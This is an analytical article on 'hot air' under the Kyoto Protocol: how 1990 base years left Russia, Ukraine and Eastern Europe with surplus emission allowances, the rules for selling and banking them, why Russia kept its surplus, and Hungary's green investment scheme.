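# Kyoto Protocol "hot air": surplus national allowances, their sale, and what they suggest for compute quotas

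## How the Kyoto Protocol left some countries with unused allowances

Critics used the term "hot air" for a large stock of unneeded emission allowances under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty adopted in December 1997 and in force from February 2005. The Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of each industrialised country and let countries sell any part of their limit they did not use. For Russia, Ukraine and much of Eastern Europe, the limits reflected emissions in 1990 or a little earlier, before their planned economies collapsed. By 2008, when the limits began to apply, these countries were emitting far less and held billions of allowances they did not need. Critics objected to selling them because a buyer could emit more without anyone else emitting less. The same problem could arise if states received national quotas for AI computing power and could sell them. No such system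 exists, so Kyoto is one of the few sources of evidence.

### From a target to a stock of allowances

The Protocol is an agreement under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Article 3 of the *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (Centre for International Law, 1997) obliges each industrialised country to keep its emissions within an "assigned amount" over the first commitment period, 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no limits. Together, the limits were meant to bring the industrialised countries' emissions at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level. They covered carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of fluorinated gas, all measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

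The assigned amount follows from a short formula:

assigned amount = emissions in the base year × target percentage × 5

The base year was normally 1990. Annex B of the treaty sets the targets as percentages of base-year emissions: 92 for the European Community, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan, Poland and Hungary, 92 for Bulgaria and Romania, 100 for Russia and Ukraine, and 110 for Iceland. Multiplying the yearly level by five gives a total for the whole period, so a country could make up for heavy fuel use in a cold 2010 winter by emitting less in 2011. *The Phantom Menace* (2012), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, gives the example of a country that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target of 90 per cent. That country receives 5 × 90,000, or 450,000, allowances.

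These allowances are called assigned amount units, or AAUs, and each one permits the emission of one tonne. Under the UNFCCC's *Modalities for the accounting of assigned amounts*, the accounting rules the parties adopted, each government issued its full stock of AAUs in an electronic national registry before any trading began. Every unit had a serial number that showed its country of origin. After the period ended, each government had to permanently withdraw, or "retire", enough units to match its emissions, and any units left over were its surplus.

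### Selling and saving

Article 17 of the Protocol allowed a government with a surplus to sell assigned amount units (AAUs) to another country with a target. The registries subtracted the units from the seller's assigned amount and added them to the buyer's, which raised the buyer's legal emissions limit by the same quantity. The article also required trading to be "supplemental to domestic actions", but the parties set no numerical limit. The UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount*, a 2008 guide for governments, states that a country could buy as many units as it liked.

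Each seller had to keep a minimum reserve of units in its registry, so that no government could sell allowances it would later need to meet its own target. The reserve was the lower of 90 per cent of the assigned amount and five times the emissions in the latest reviewed inventory. For a country far below its target, the inventory figure was much lower, so the country could sell roughly everything above its current emissions. The rule therefore did almost nothing to limit sales of surplus allowances.

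Countries could also save their unused units. Under Article 3.13, a country whose emissions came in below its assigned amount could ask to add the difference to its allowance for later periods, which is called carry-over or banking. The accounting rules set no limit on carrying over AAUs, but for each of the two main kinds of credit from emission-cutting projects, they limited carry-over to 2.5 per cent of the country's assigned amount. Carbon Market Watch accepts that banking can be useful because it lets a country that cuts more than it must benefit later, which rewards early action and steadies the price of carbon across periods. This reasoning assumes that the saved units represent extra effort. If they don't, banking extends the effect of an over-generous target beyond the period for which governments set it. In 2012 the parties adopted a rule to stop countries building up new surpluses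 of this kind (Carbon Market Watch 2013), but the 1997 rules had no such provision.

### A base year before the collapse

The surplus came mainly from the first term in the formula. Carbon dioxide emissions in the former Soviet Union peaked in the late 1980s and dropped sharply in the early 1990s, according to *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001). Many old industrial plants shut down, and emissions stayed low even when the economies began to recover. By Carbon Market Watch's figures, Russia's emissions fell by about a third between 1990 and 2008, from 3.32 billion to 2.24 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and Ukraine's fell by more than half, from 0.92 billion to 0.43 billion.

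Most of this had already happened when the negotiators met in Kyoto, and they knew it. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a drafting history written for the UNFCCC, dates the first complaint to a negotiating session in July and August 1997. The European Union warned there that countries might meet their targets by buying past reductions in the East, without any further cuts. It wanted a rule that emission levels reached before the trading system started could not serve as a basis for trading, which would have removed most of the problem. The rule stayed in the negotiating text, in square brackets to mark it as disputed, until the Kyoto conference, where the chairman of the talks, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, left it out of the draft he issued on 9 December.

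The same draft gave Russia and Ukraine targets of 95 per cent. On the last night, Estrada invited governments to bring their final numbers to the podium, and the secretariat typed them into a blank annex. Russia and Ukraine submitted 100 per cent. The conference adopted the list with hardly any debate.

That last-minute concession accounted for only a small part of Ukraine's surplus. The five percentage points gave Ukraine about 230 million AAUs over the period, out of an eventual surplus of some 2.6 billion. Ukraine would have had no surplus only with a target of about 43 percent of its 1990 emissions, and the strictest target any country accepted at Kyoto was 92 percent. Once governments had chosen 1990 as the baseline, a large surplus was close to unavoidable, unless they also restricted its sale.

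Some countries obtained an even more favourable yardstick. In 1996 the parties to the Convention had allowed four states in transition to a market economy to measure themselves against years before 1990, and Article 3.5 of the Protocol took these choices over:

| Country | Base year | Target (per cent of base year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulgaria | 1988 | 92 |
| Hungary | average of 1985–1987 | 94 |
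| Poland | 1988 | 94 |
| Romania | 1989 | 92 |

The United States had argued for a single base year for everyone, while Poland and the European Union wanted to keep the exceptions. Depledge records that the paragraphs containing the exceptions were the first that the Kyoto conference provisionally agreed. The exceptions loosened the four countries' targets. Victor and colleagues calculated that these countries' carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had been 15 to 17 per cent higher in the earlier base years than in 1990. If a country's base-year emissions were 16 per cent above its 1990 level and its target was 94 per cent of base-year emissions, it could emit 0.94 × 1.16, or 109 per cent of its 1990 level. Its nominal cut of 6 per cent therefore allowed 9 per cent growth from 1990. Victor and colleagues found that, for Eastern Europe as a whole, the change of base years turned an average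 target of 7 per cent below 1990 emissions into one of 3.3 per cent above them.

The Czech Republic proposed that countries also receive credit for any reductions below 1990 levels that they achieved by 2000, years before the limits applied. Poland raised the idea again in October 1997, but governments refused it. These credits would have added to the surplus that the base year already produced.

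Ukraine is the clearest example. It emitted 0.92 billion tonnes in 1990 and its target was 100 per cent of that level, so its stock for the five years was 0.92 × 1.00 × 5, or 4.6 billion AAUs. According to a cabinet resolution of January 2016, summarised in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012*, the country emitted around 400 million tonnes a year, about 2 billion in all, and so used 43 per cent of its quota. It sold about 600 million units and had about 2 billion left over, nearly as many as it had needed to cover its emissions for the five years.

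### Hot air and earned surplus

A surplus is a matter of record: anyone can subtract emissions from allowances. Hot air is a narrower idea. Woerdman (2005), in *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol*, defines it as the gap between a country's official ceiling and its business-as-usual emissions, meaning the emissions it would have had if there were no ceiling. The rest of a surplus, if there is any, comes from measures that pushed emissions below that path. For a country whose ceiling is above business as usual, the sum looks like this:

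surplus = (allowances − business-as-usual emissions) + (business-as-usual emissions − actual emissions)

The first bracket is hot air and the second is earned surplus. Suppose a country holds 100 allowances and emits 60. If it would have emitted 60 with no climate policy at all, all 40 spare allowances are hot air. If it would have emitted 90, and reached 60 by insulating houses and closing coal plants, then 10 are hot air and the country earned the other 30. Its registry shows 40 spare allowances either way, and their serial numbers don't indicate which are hot air.

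Nobody can observe business-as-usual emissions. They have to be forecast before the period starts, and even afterwards they are a guess about a history that did not happen. Victor and colleagues showed how much the surplus depends on these estimates by calculating it for Russia and Ukraine combined in 2008–2012 under six scenarios of the world's energy future, counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Four of the scenarios assumed no new climate policy. Among those four, the surplus was 12 million tonnes of carbon (about 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide) with fast growth and heavy use of coal. With a long economic slump, it was 1,117 million tonnes of carbon (about 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide), more than ninety times as much. The slump was their middle scenario and the one that reviewers thought most likely.

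The two remaining scenarios included a rising carbon tax. Both produced a surplus of around 700 million tonnes of carbon, which was smaller than the surplus from the slump without a tax. A weak economy can yield more spare allowances than a serious policy, so a big surplus is poor evidence of effort to cut emissions.

There are also cases that no model would settle. A government that stops subsidising gas because it has run out of money will reduce emissions, but whether that counts as policy or business as usual depends on what one thinks it would have done without the Protocol. The 2009 recession cut Ukraine's emissions from 0.43 to 0.37 billion tonnes in one year, which enlarged the surplus without any deliberate effort. Such doubts matter little for Ukraine, because its emissions had fallen steeply well before the Protocol existed, and most of its 2.6 billion spare units look like hot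 air on any baseline that starts from conditions in 1997. The doubts matter more in countries where a smaller fall in emissions coincided with real reforms.

### What a sale does to total emissions

Two imaginary states, a seller and a buyer, show why the distinction matters. Each holds 100 allowances. The seller's economy has shrunk, and it emits 60 whatever happens in the market. The buyer would like to emit 130, but if it cannot trade, it has to cut its emissions to 100 to comply.

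| | Allowances at the start | Emissions without trade | Emissions if the buyer acquires 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Buyer | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 190 |

The sale raises total emissions by 30. The cap of 200 holds in both cases, and both states comply in both cases.

Suppose instead that the seller would have emitted 100, and it spends money to get down to 70 because it can sell the 30 units this frees. Total emissions are 200 without trade (100 + 100) and 200 with it (70 + 130). The market has moved a cut from a place where it was expensive to one where it was cheap, which is the purpose of emissions trading. The UNFCCC manual notes that trading redistributes the total assigned amount without changing it, which is correct in both examples. But a fixed number of allowances means a fixed quantity of emissions only if countries would have used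 all of them without trade.

The increase of 30 in the table assumes that the buyer would otherwise have cut its own emissions. If it would have emitted 130 anyway and missed its target, the total is 190 with or without the sale, and the purchase only lets the buyer meet its target on paper. If it would instead have bought from a third country that cut emissions in order to sell allowances, the total still rises by 30, but the increase occurs in the third country, which no longer has a reason to make the cut. A country that would have met its target comfortably doesn't need to buy allowances.

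The total of 160 is a lasting gain only if the seller's 40 spare units never cover any emissions. With unlimited carry-over, the seller could keep them and use or sell them in a later period. In that case, refusing to buy them only postpones the extra emissions. To secure the gain, somebody has to cancel the units, or the rules have to stop them from counting later.

### The sellers' case

There is a serious argument that neither the allocation nor the sale of surplus allowances was wrong. The countries that sold allowances had received them under a treaty that every buyer had also signed and that openly stated the base years. If total emissions stay under the agreed cap, the parties have kept their promise, which Woerdman calls environmental effectiveness in the formal sense. In his account, the objection to hot air rests on a more demanding, ethical standard, under which countries should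 forgo a lawful and profitable trade so that emissions end up lower than they agreed.

The sellers could also argue that they had earned the surplus through economic hardship. Woerdman cites the Russian energy economist Igor Bashmakov, who regarded the tradable surplus as legitimate compensation for the reductions that came with the break-up of the planned economies. Those reductions did lower the emissions reaching the atmosphere. Victor and colleagues found that in the early 1990s the emissions of the industrialised world as a whole tracked their "green" scenarios most closely, because of the deep fall in the former communist countries. Western governments could point to a falling total while people in Russia and Ukraine bore most of the hardship. It was also not obvious in 1997 that the slump would last. During the talks Russia had asked that countries in transition be allowed to stay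 at 1990 levels until their income per head caught up with that of other industrialised countries. On this view, a target of 100 per cent of 1990 emissions gave these countries room to recover, and the surplus arose because the recovery came late.

The claim to compensation is hard to dismiss, but it does not change the numbers in the table. The collapse would have happened without the Protocol, so paying for it in 2009 brings no further reduction. Compensating the sellers by buying their allowances also gives the buyer a right to emit. A plain transfer of money would have compensated them just as well and left total emissions at 160, though a defender of the surplus can fairly reply that rich countries would not have made such a transfer.

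The sellers' best argument is probably that the targets themselves depended on trade. Woerdman points out that governments set them expecting to trade, whereas critics take the targets as given when they assess the effect of trade. The United States first offered only to hold emissions at the 1990 level, and it accepted a 7 per cent cut with the prospect of cheap allowances from Russia and Ukraine. Woerdman cites a model by the economist Jan-Tjeerd Boom in which the United States would have insisted on a looser target if the European Union had blocked the surplus, possibly looser by more than the whole volume of hot air. On this view, 190 should be compared with whatever the two states would have agreed to if no surplus had been available, which might have been 200 or more, or no treaty at all.

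This may well be right about 1997, but it depends on what treaty governments would otherwise have signed, which also can't be observed. The bargain also gives governments a reason to hold out for loose targets in any later agreement, because a loose target is worth money. Woerdman himself thought it naive to expect hot air to occur only once. The bargain did not last. The United States withdrew from the Protocol in March 2001, which removed its 7 per cent cut but left the Russian and Ukrainian allowances in place. The United States had also been the largest prospective buyer, so prices and Russia's expected revenue fell.

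## Russia: the largest surplus, most of it never sold

Before the American withdrawal, Victor and colleagues valued the combined Russian and Ukrainian surplus at $22 billion to $170 billion over the five years in their central scenario, a long economic slump. The low figure assumes a price of $20 per tonne of carbon, in line with an official American estimate that many analysts thought too optimistic. The high figure assumes $150, which allows for badly working markets. A tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it burns, so these prices equal about $5.50 and $41 per AAU. At the high price, the two countries would have received $34 billion a year, compared with the roughly $10 billion Russia earned from natural gas exports in 1997.

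### The forecast

The surplus turned out larger than in any of the six scenarios. According to the UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation* (2016), Russia had 16.62 billion AAUs and emitted 11.19 billion tonnes, which left a surplus of 5.43 billion. Converted to carbon dioxide, the forecasts compare with the outcome as follows:

| Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 2008–2012 | Smallest forecast | Central forecast | Actual surplus |
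| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 0.03 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Ukraine | 0.01 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Both | 0.04 | 4.1 | 8.0 |

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts counted only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, about 79 per cent of Russia's emissions in 1990, while the final accounts include all six gases. It is fairer to compare the share of allowances left unused. The central forecast was 27 per cent for both Russia and Ukraine. The actual share was 33 per cent for Russia and 57 per cent for Ukraine.

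Victor and colleagues also expected Russia to sell its surplus quickly rather than save it. Governments were going to renegotiate the targets every five years, and a country that still held a large surplus would probably lose it in the next round, much as an office that underspends its budget gets a smaller one the following year.

Victor and colleagues also thought it plausible that Russia and Ukraine would limit their sales to keep the price up, as OPEC does with oil. They cited a model by MacCracken and colleagues in which Russia and Eastern Europe acted as a monopoly and raised the price from $73 to $105 per tonne of carbon. Victor and colleagues call this an increase of one-third, but it is 44 per cent. The sellers' profits in the model rose by only 10 per cent. Competition from the Clean Development Mechanism, the Protocol's scheme for credits from projects in developing countries,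 could weaken the sellers' power to raise the price. If such credits were plentiful, the price might fall to a few dollars per tonne of carbon and the whole transfer to $10 billion or less.

Their last prediction was that Russia would leave the Protocol once its surplus and the income from it ran out. They based this on studies which found that the Soviet Union kept to environmental agreements when this was strictly in its interest. With fast growth and heavy use of coal, Russia might leave as early as 2011. In the central scenario, it would have had spare allowances until 2040 if its ceiling had stayed permanently at the 1990 level.

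None of this implied that Russia would keep nearly all of its surplus. A government that expects to lose its surplus sells it, and a monopolist holds back some of its stock but still sells a good part of it.

### The price of Russia's participation

Persson and Azar (2003) used an energy-system model in *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol* to estimate the effect of the American withdrawal, and found that the price of allowances would drop substantially. Without the United States, the remaining countries could meet their combined target. Russia and Ukraine, as the dominant sellers, might still push the price up, but Persson and Azar doubted that the European Union, Japan and Canada would support paying billions of dollars for no reduction in emissions.

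The withdrawal also made Russia's ratification more valuable. The Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had emitted at least 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide in 1990. Once the United States had left, the others could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia, as Morel and Shishlov (2014) explain in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*. Russia therefore had something close to a veto over the targets of Europe and Japan. It ratified in 2004, which brought the treaty into force.

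Money was part of Russia's decision to ratify. Officials in Moscow estimated at the time that Russian companies could attract $6 billion to $9 billion to invest in cutting emissions, according to Bellona (2009), a Norwegian environmental group. Officials close to the talks told Bellona that Russia had delayed because it was still calculating what it would earn from carbon trading. The European Union also supported Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization in exchange for ratification, as den Elzen, Roelfsema and Slingerland (2009) note in *Too hot to handle*, a study for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency.

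These events support the argument that the surplus was a condition of Russia's participation rather than a design error. *Dangers of the Endgame*, a paper from Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute, reports that Russia regarded both the surplus and the trading mechanisms as a right it had been promised at Kyoto. If Russia would have stayed out without them, the alternative to a treaty with hot air was no binding targets for anyone.

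The argument explains why Russia needed some inducement, but not why the inducement had to be so large. With a target of 80 per cent of its 1990 emissions, Russia would have received 13.3 billion AAUs, still about 2.1 billion more than it needed. A defender of the original target can answer that nobody knew this in advance. Bellona reported that Russian emissions had risen 15 per cent since 1998, and a government hoping for rapid growth could reasonably have refused a target that later proved harmless. It is also hard to tell how much of the inducement came from the surplus, since the same bargain included support for Russia's membership of the World Trade Organization.

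However much the surplus influenced Russia's decision to ratify, it did so because Russia expected to earn money from selling it. Victor and colleagues had doubted that governments would ratify a treaty containing such a windfall. Governments did ratify it, after the United States, which would probably have paid for most of the windfall, had withdrawn.

### What the registry shows

Direct sales of AAUs should be visible in the UNFCCC's *Total quantities of Kyoto Protocol units by account type*, a set of yearly tables for each national registry. At the end of 2010, three years into the period, Russia's registry held 16.613 billion of its original 16.617 billion AAUs. The table for 2011 implies that about 28.0 million had left the registry by the end of that year.

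Almost all of these had become project credits under Joint Implementation, which lets a government convert some of its allowances into credits for emission-cutting projects. The Moscow Times' *Russia to Issue 100 Million Carbon Credits* (2012) reports that Russia had issued 28.6 million credits by mid-February 2012, including 0.6 million since the start of the year. That puts the total at the end of 2011 at about 28.0 million, the same number as had left the registry. There is no sign of a direct sale in the first four years of the period.

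For the time after 2011 the evidence is less exact. By the final UNFCCC table, 261 million AAUs had left in all:

| What became of Russia's AAUs | Billion | Per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retired to cover emissions in 2008–2012 | 11.19 | 67.3 |
| Cancelled to account for deforestation and other land use | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Left the registry, as project credits or through sales | 0.26 | 1.6 |
| Unused | 5.14 | 30.9 |
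| Total | 16.62 | 100 |

The table does not separate conversions from sales, so 261 million is an upper limit on direct sales. The true number is probably close to zero, because conversions could easily account for the whole amount. Sberbank, the state-owned bank that administered the projects, expected to deliver about 100 million project credits in 2012 alone, and a government decree of September 2011 had set a ceiling of 300 million AAUs.

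About 95 per cent of the surplus was therefore still in the registry at the end. Reports often give a higher figure. Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* (2015), for example, puts Russia's leftover stock at 5.8 billion units, out of more than 13 billion for all countries with targets. The difference is mainly 0.63 billion removal units, which a country receives for carbon that its forests and soils absorb. Adding these and 12 million leftover project credits to the 5.14 billion AAUs gives 5.78 billion.

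### Why Russia kept its allowances

Russian officials said early on that they meant to save the surplus. At the UN climate talks in Poznań in December 2008, Viktor Blinov, the deputy head of the Russian delegation, ruled out sales. He said Russia would keep its spare allowances beyond 2012 and use them to comply with the next treaty, so that its economy had more room to develop. The Moscow Times' *Kyoto Carbon Emission Credits Not For Sale*, which reported his remarks, valued the allowances at €46 billion, based on a World Bank estimate of 3.3 billion tonnes and a price of €14.10 for a similar credit. This figure unrealistically assumes that Russia could have sold everything without lowering the price, but Russia was clearly giving up a chance at substantial income.

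The plan was sensible under the rules of the time, which allowed unlimited carry-over of AAUs. It became riskier as governments began negotiating what would follow the first period. Before the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, Russia pressed for a guarantee that it could keep its surplus. Igor Bashmakov, the energy economist who saw the surplus as compensation for the collapse, was advising the Kremlin on climate policy. He told reporters that Russia had "paid a high price for this reduction" and needed the allowances as a strategic reserve so that its leaders could confidently commit to further cuts. Den Elzen and colleagues likewise write that the government saw the surplus as a rightful asset and might refuse any agreement that took all of it away.

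Russia's own proposals left it little need for a reserve in case its emissions grew faster than planned. President Dmitry Medvedev offered a 2020 target of 20 to 25 per cent below the 1990 level, although emissions were already 34 per cent below that level. Den Elzen and colleagues calculated that such a target would add 2.2 billion tonnes to Russia's surplus between 2013 and 2020.

Slow administration also kept allowances off the market. Neighbouring Japan was looking for ways to meet its target, but the two countries had not cooperated on Kyoto-related work. Korppoo and Ikeda (2006), in *Russia and Japan*, blamed Russia's lack of preparation. In March 2008 Vsevolod Gavrilov, who was in charge of carrying out the Protocol in Russia, said that the best approach was "forbidding everything but allowing certain things to go forward" (Bellona 2008).

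The government departed from Blinov's position at one point and asked Sberbank to start selling spare AAUs, according to a report by the market news service Point Carbon in The Moscow Times' *Sberbank to Sell Spare Emission Allowances*. If the bank sold any, the sales were too small to show in the registry by the end of 2011.

Even a determined seller would have struggled to sell billions of units. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* that only nine of the 36 countries that took full part in the first period emitted more than their targets allowed. Countries that needed allowances could buy from other sellers, and their governments would have had to justify buying hot air to their own citizens. A green investment scheme, in which the seller promises to spend the proceeds on cutting emissions or related work, could have made the purchases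 easier to justify, but Russia was unlikely to offer a credible one. In the late 1990s it had joined the United States and six other governments in opposing any rule that tied carbon revenue to particular uses. Victor and colleagues favoured such a rule and expected that without it the money would pass into private hands and worsen corruption.

Russia's handling of projects also gave buyers little confidence. The Danish Energy Agency paid for emission cuts abroad to help Denmark meet its target. In 2011 it withdrew from all its Russian projects, citing Sberbank's role in contract negotiations, The Moscow Times (2011) reported.

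Of these explanations, Russia's decision to save the surplus has the best direct evidence, because an official announced it in the first year of the period, when prices were still high. Buyers' reluctance may have mattered just as much, but Russia never offered a large quantity for sale, so there is no record of how many units buyers would have refused.

### How the predictions fared

The predicted quick sale did not happen, but Victor and colleagues were right that an unspent surplus was at risk. At Doha in 2012, other governments restricted the use of old surpluses and barred countries without a second-period target from selling theirs. Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs* describes the objections of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to a related rule against new surpluses. Victor and colleagues overestimated how strongly Russia would respond to the risk, and they paid little attention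 to the buyers. They had dismissed the idea that buying countries would organise block purchases, because they thought liberal governments would not want to draw public attention to the payments. But only governments could use AAUs directly, and European companies could use them in the EU carbon market only after conversion into project credits. Every direct purchase of AAUs was therefore a public decision that could embarrass the buying government in the same way.

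The evidence on market power is mixed. In 2012 Gavrilov, who had moved to Sberbank, defended the 300 million ceiling, saying "We are not interested in reducing prices." The Moscow Times had suggested a further motive in 2008. A high carbon price helps the world's largest gas producer even if it sells no allowances, because gas-fired power stations need about half as many emission permits as coal-fired ones.

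Den Elzen and colleagues tested the effect of withholding with a model of the carbon market in 2020. It covered the old Kyoto surplus and the new one that weak targets would create:

| Surplus on the market | Carbon price (dollars per tonne) | Net revenue of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus in 2020 (billion dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old and new | 5 | 11 |
| New only | 15 | 19 |
| None | 24 | 12 |

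In this model, the countries earned slightly more by selling none of their surplus than by selling all of it, because their project and forest credits then sold at a much higher price. They earned the most by withholding the old Kyoto surplus and selling the new one. But the model assumed a new treaty, with American demand and a new Russian allocation. Without those, Russia would have had no new surplus to sell at the higher price.

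In the actual market, Russian restraint did not keep the price up, although the price might have fallen further if Russia had sold freely. The credit that cost €14.10 in December 2008 was closely comparable to the Russian project credits of February 2012, and Sberbank valued 100 million of those at €500 million, or €5 each. Restraint also brought in little money. Even if all 261 million units that left the registry had sold at the 2008 price, they would have earned less than €4 billion, far below even the $22 billion in the central forecast. Victor and colleagues came closer when they noted in passing that cheap credits from developing countries might reduce the transfer to $10 billion or less.

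Russia did decline to take a target for the second period, but it still had a surplus of more than 5 billion AAUs. The prediction fits better if income mattered more than the surplus itself, because Russia had never earned much from it. Even so, money alone does not easily explain the timing. Oliphant (2011) reported in *Russia Intransigent on Kyoto Protocol Extension* that the country's chief climate negotiator, Oleg Shamanov, said in November 2011 that Russia would "never" sign up because a second period would not cover every country. This was a year before the Doha restrictions, when Russia still hoped to keep the surplus. At the Durban conference the following month, its delegates refused a new target and insisted on carry-over at once, according to Bellona (2011).

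Russia also kept to its existing obligations, retiring enough AAUs to cover its emissions and submitting its closing accounts. This required very little of Russia, which fits the older finding about Soviet conduct. In those accounts, the Russian Federation's *Report upon expiration of the additional period for fulfilling commitments* (2015), the government gave up the plan Blinov had announced seven years earlier. The UNFCCC's *Report on the individual review of the report upon expiration* (2016) lists 5,141,806,703 AAUs as available for carry-over, and Russia asked to carry over none.

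## Why buyers held back, and how Hungary tried to win them over

Hungary, Latvia, Romania and several of their neighbours, unlike Russia, wanted to sell their surpluses, but the governments most likely to need their allowances had said publicly that they would not buy hot air. The sellers responded with green investment schemes, in which they promised to spend the proceeds on cutting emissions. Hungary was the first country to pass a law for such a scheme and the first to announce a sale.

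### The buyers' objections

The European Union first tried to deal with hot air through the treaty's rules. It pressed, in the negotiations after Kyoto, for a numerical ceiling on how much of its target a country could meet by buying abroad instead of cutting emissions at home. Countries that expected to buy heavily opposed this, and the detailed rules of 2001 required only that domestic action make up a significant part of each country's effort. The ceiling would have been poorly targeted anyway, because it would have restricted purchases of real reductions as much as purchases of hot air, and a government could still have filled its permitted share with the cheapest surplus.

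With no ceiling in force, each government set its own standard. Sharmina, Tuerk and colleagues (2009) report in *Green investment schemes* that most potential buyers had ruled out surplus AAUs that did not come from real emission cuts. They included Japan and a majority of the EU-15, the fifteen countries that belonged to the Union before 2004. In *Green Investment Scheme (GIS)*, a master's thesis from Central European University in Budapest, Qiao (2008) attributes these promises to pressure from environmental groups and the public.

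Part of the objection was that governments paid for AAUs out of taxes. Sharmina and colleagues note that taxpayers typically expect such spending to help limit climate change, but a purchase of pure hot air buys only an entry in a registry, with no benefit to the climate.

These promises had no legal force, and they were fairly cheap to keep while governments could buy large numbers of project credits instead. Some buyers also had a selfish reason to care how a seller spent the money. Sharmina and colleagues expected EU countries to spend €3.8 billion to €4.0 billion on AAUs, and suggested that these countries favour sellers inside the EU. A block of flats insulated in Budapest would still be saving energy after 2012, when its lower emissions would help the EU meet its next target.

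### Supply and demand in late 2008

If every country with a surplus had offered all of it, the market would have had an excess of 1.3 billion AAUs a year, or 6.5 billion over the five years, according to estimates reported by Sharmina and colleagues. Countries short of allowances, excluding Canada, needed 557 million tonnes a year, or about 2.8 billion in total. They expected to cover most of this with project credits, which analysts forecast would reach a little under 2 billion by mid-2013, and with allowances for carbon absorbed by their forests. That left demand for about 900 million AAUs over the whole period, roughly a seventh of the potential excess.

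An earlier estimate that Qiao cites put demand much higher, at 2.0 billion to 4.8 billion, against a supply of 6.1 billion to 7.3 billion. The two estimates are probably compatible, because the 2.8 billion that countries needed before counting project credits falls inside the earlier range. The difference may come mostly from how many of those credits each estimate subtracts.

Despite this excess, analysts in November 2008 thought AAUs would trade at around €10, because they expected sellers to hold back most of the surplus. The analysis firm Point Carbon forecast that Russia would sell nothing, while Poland, the Czech Republic and Romania would each sell up to 100 million, Hungary 50 million and Latvia 30 million. Estimates for Ukraine ranged from 100 million to 1.2 billion. Total supply would therefore be between 480 million and 1.58 billion, compared with demand of 900 million. Whether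 the other sellers would find enough buyers depended largely on how much Ukraine sold.

The financial crisis had already lowered prices. The forecast of €10 was below what buyers had paid in several deals that autumn, and some sellers were reportedly postponing sales. Buyers could be selective, and Sharmina and colleagues found that they cared most about whether a scheme produced real climate benefits, then about price and the size of those benefits. A small seller such as Hungary therefore had a reason to adopt strict rules early.

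### From the sale to the final audit

The schemes differed from country to country, but a sale under Hungary's rules went roughly as follows:

1. The seller and the buyer sign a contract that sets the number of AAUs, the price and the kinds of project that the money will fund. Most sellers offered buyers a list of projects and did not promise a particular number of tonnes.

2. The buyer pays into an earmarked account. Sharmina and colleagues recommended an account from which the government could not legally pay for anything else, because governments in the region had large budget problems and weak financial discipline.

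3. The seller chooses projects. It can set national priorities itself, or invite applications and rank them by the reductions they offer. In Hungary the environment ministry published calls for applications.

4. The seller checks the results. For small projects, Hungary planned to calculate the savings on paper, inspect some sites at random and check performance after completion. Large projects had to follow ISO 14064, an international standard for measuring greenhouse gas emissions.

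5. An auditor reports to the buyer within 120 days of the end of each year, and the buyer has 60 days to comment or ask for more information. After the monitoring period, a final report covers both the money and the environmental results. These deadlines come from a 2011 audit by Hungary's State Audit Office, Állami Számvevőszék's *a légszennyezés ellen és a klímapolitika terén tett intézkedések hatásának ellenőrzéséről* (2011).

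No international rule required any of this. The Kyoto rules covered the transfer of the AAUs, and the two governments decided between themselves how the proceeds would be used. A seller could have spent the money on roads, and the AAUs would still have counted towards the buyer's target.

Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a project earned credits only after someone had verified its reductions. In a green investment scheme, the buyer received its AAUs at the start, and the cuts came later, if at all. This suited building renovation, which needs most of its money up front. But once the buyer had paid, it had little leverage beyond whatever the contract allowed and the threat of not buying again. One Japanese trading house that negotiated with Hungary in 2010 wanted the government to start spending the money within 90 days of receiving it.

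### Which projects counted

Hard greening means spending on projects with measurable emission cuts, such as insulation or new boilers. Soft greening covers activities such as training and public information campaigns, which may well reduce emissions, but by an amount nobody can measure. Sharmina and colleagues accepted that soft greening can make hard greening more effective, but they wanted to keep it small because money for it is easier to misuse. Hungary was the only seller they studied that excluded soft greening altogether. Ukraine, whose spending was later the subject of a long dispute, planned to spend a quarter of its revenue on it after 2009.

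Even a measurable cut is worth nothing as compensation if it would have happened anyway. Sharmina and colleagues distinguish three tests of additionality:

- **Legal additionality:** no law already obliges anyone to carry out the project.
- **Financial additionality:** no other public programme is paying for the same reduction.
- **Environmental additionality:** the project brings a new benefit for the climate.

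If a landlord insulates a building because a new building code requires it, the project fails the legal test. If an EU fund has already paid for the work, the project fails the financial test. If the landlord would have insulated the building this year anyway to save on heating, the grant has brought no new benefit, even though the building's emissions fall.

The environmental test is the hardest to apply, because it depends on the same kind of unobservable baseline as hot air itself. *Green Investment Scheme* (2008), a case study of Hungary by Sharmina, Ürge-Vorsatz and Feiler, estimates that owners could avoid 37 per cent of emissions from buildings in the region at a net profit. Buildings are therefore an attractive place to spend, but it is less clear why owners would need a grant for profitable work. Sharmina and colleagues reply that existing policies and funds had reached very little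 of the old building stock. Hungary tried to address the problem by choosing types of work that would rarely go ahead without support. The study describes the scheme as a complement to other subsidies, aimed at building projects that those programmes supported poorly.

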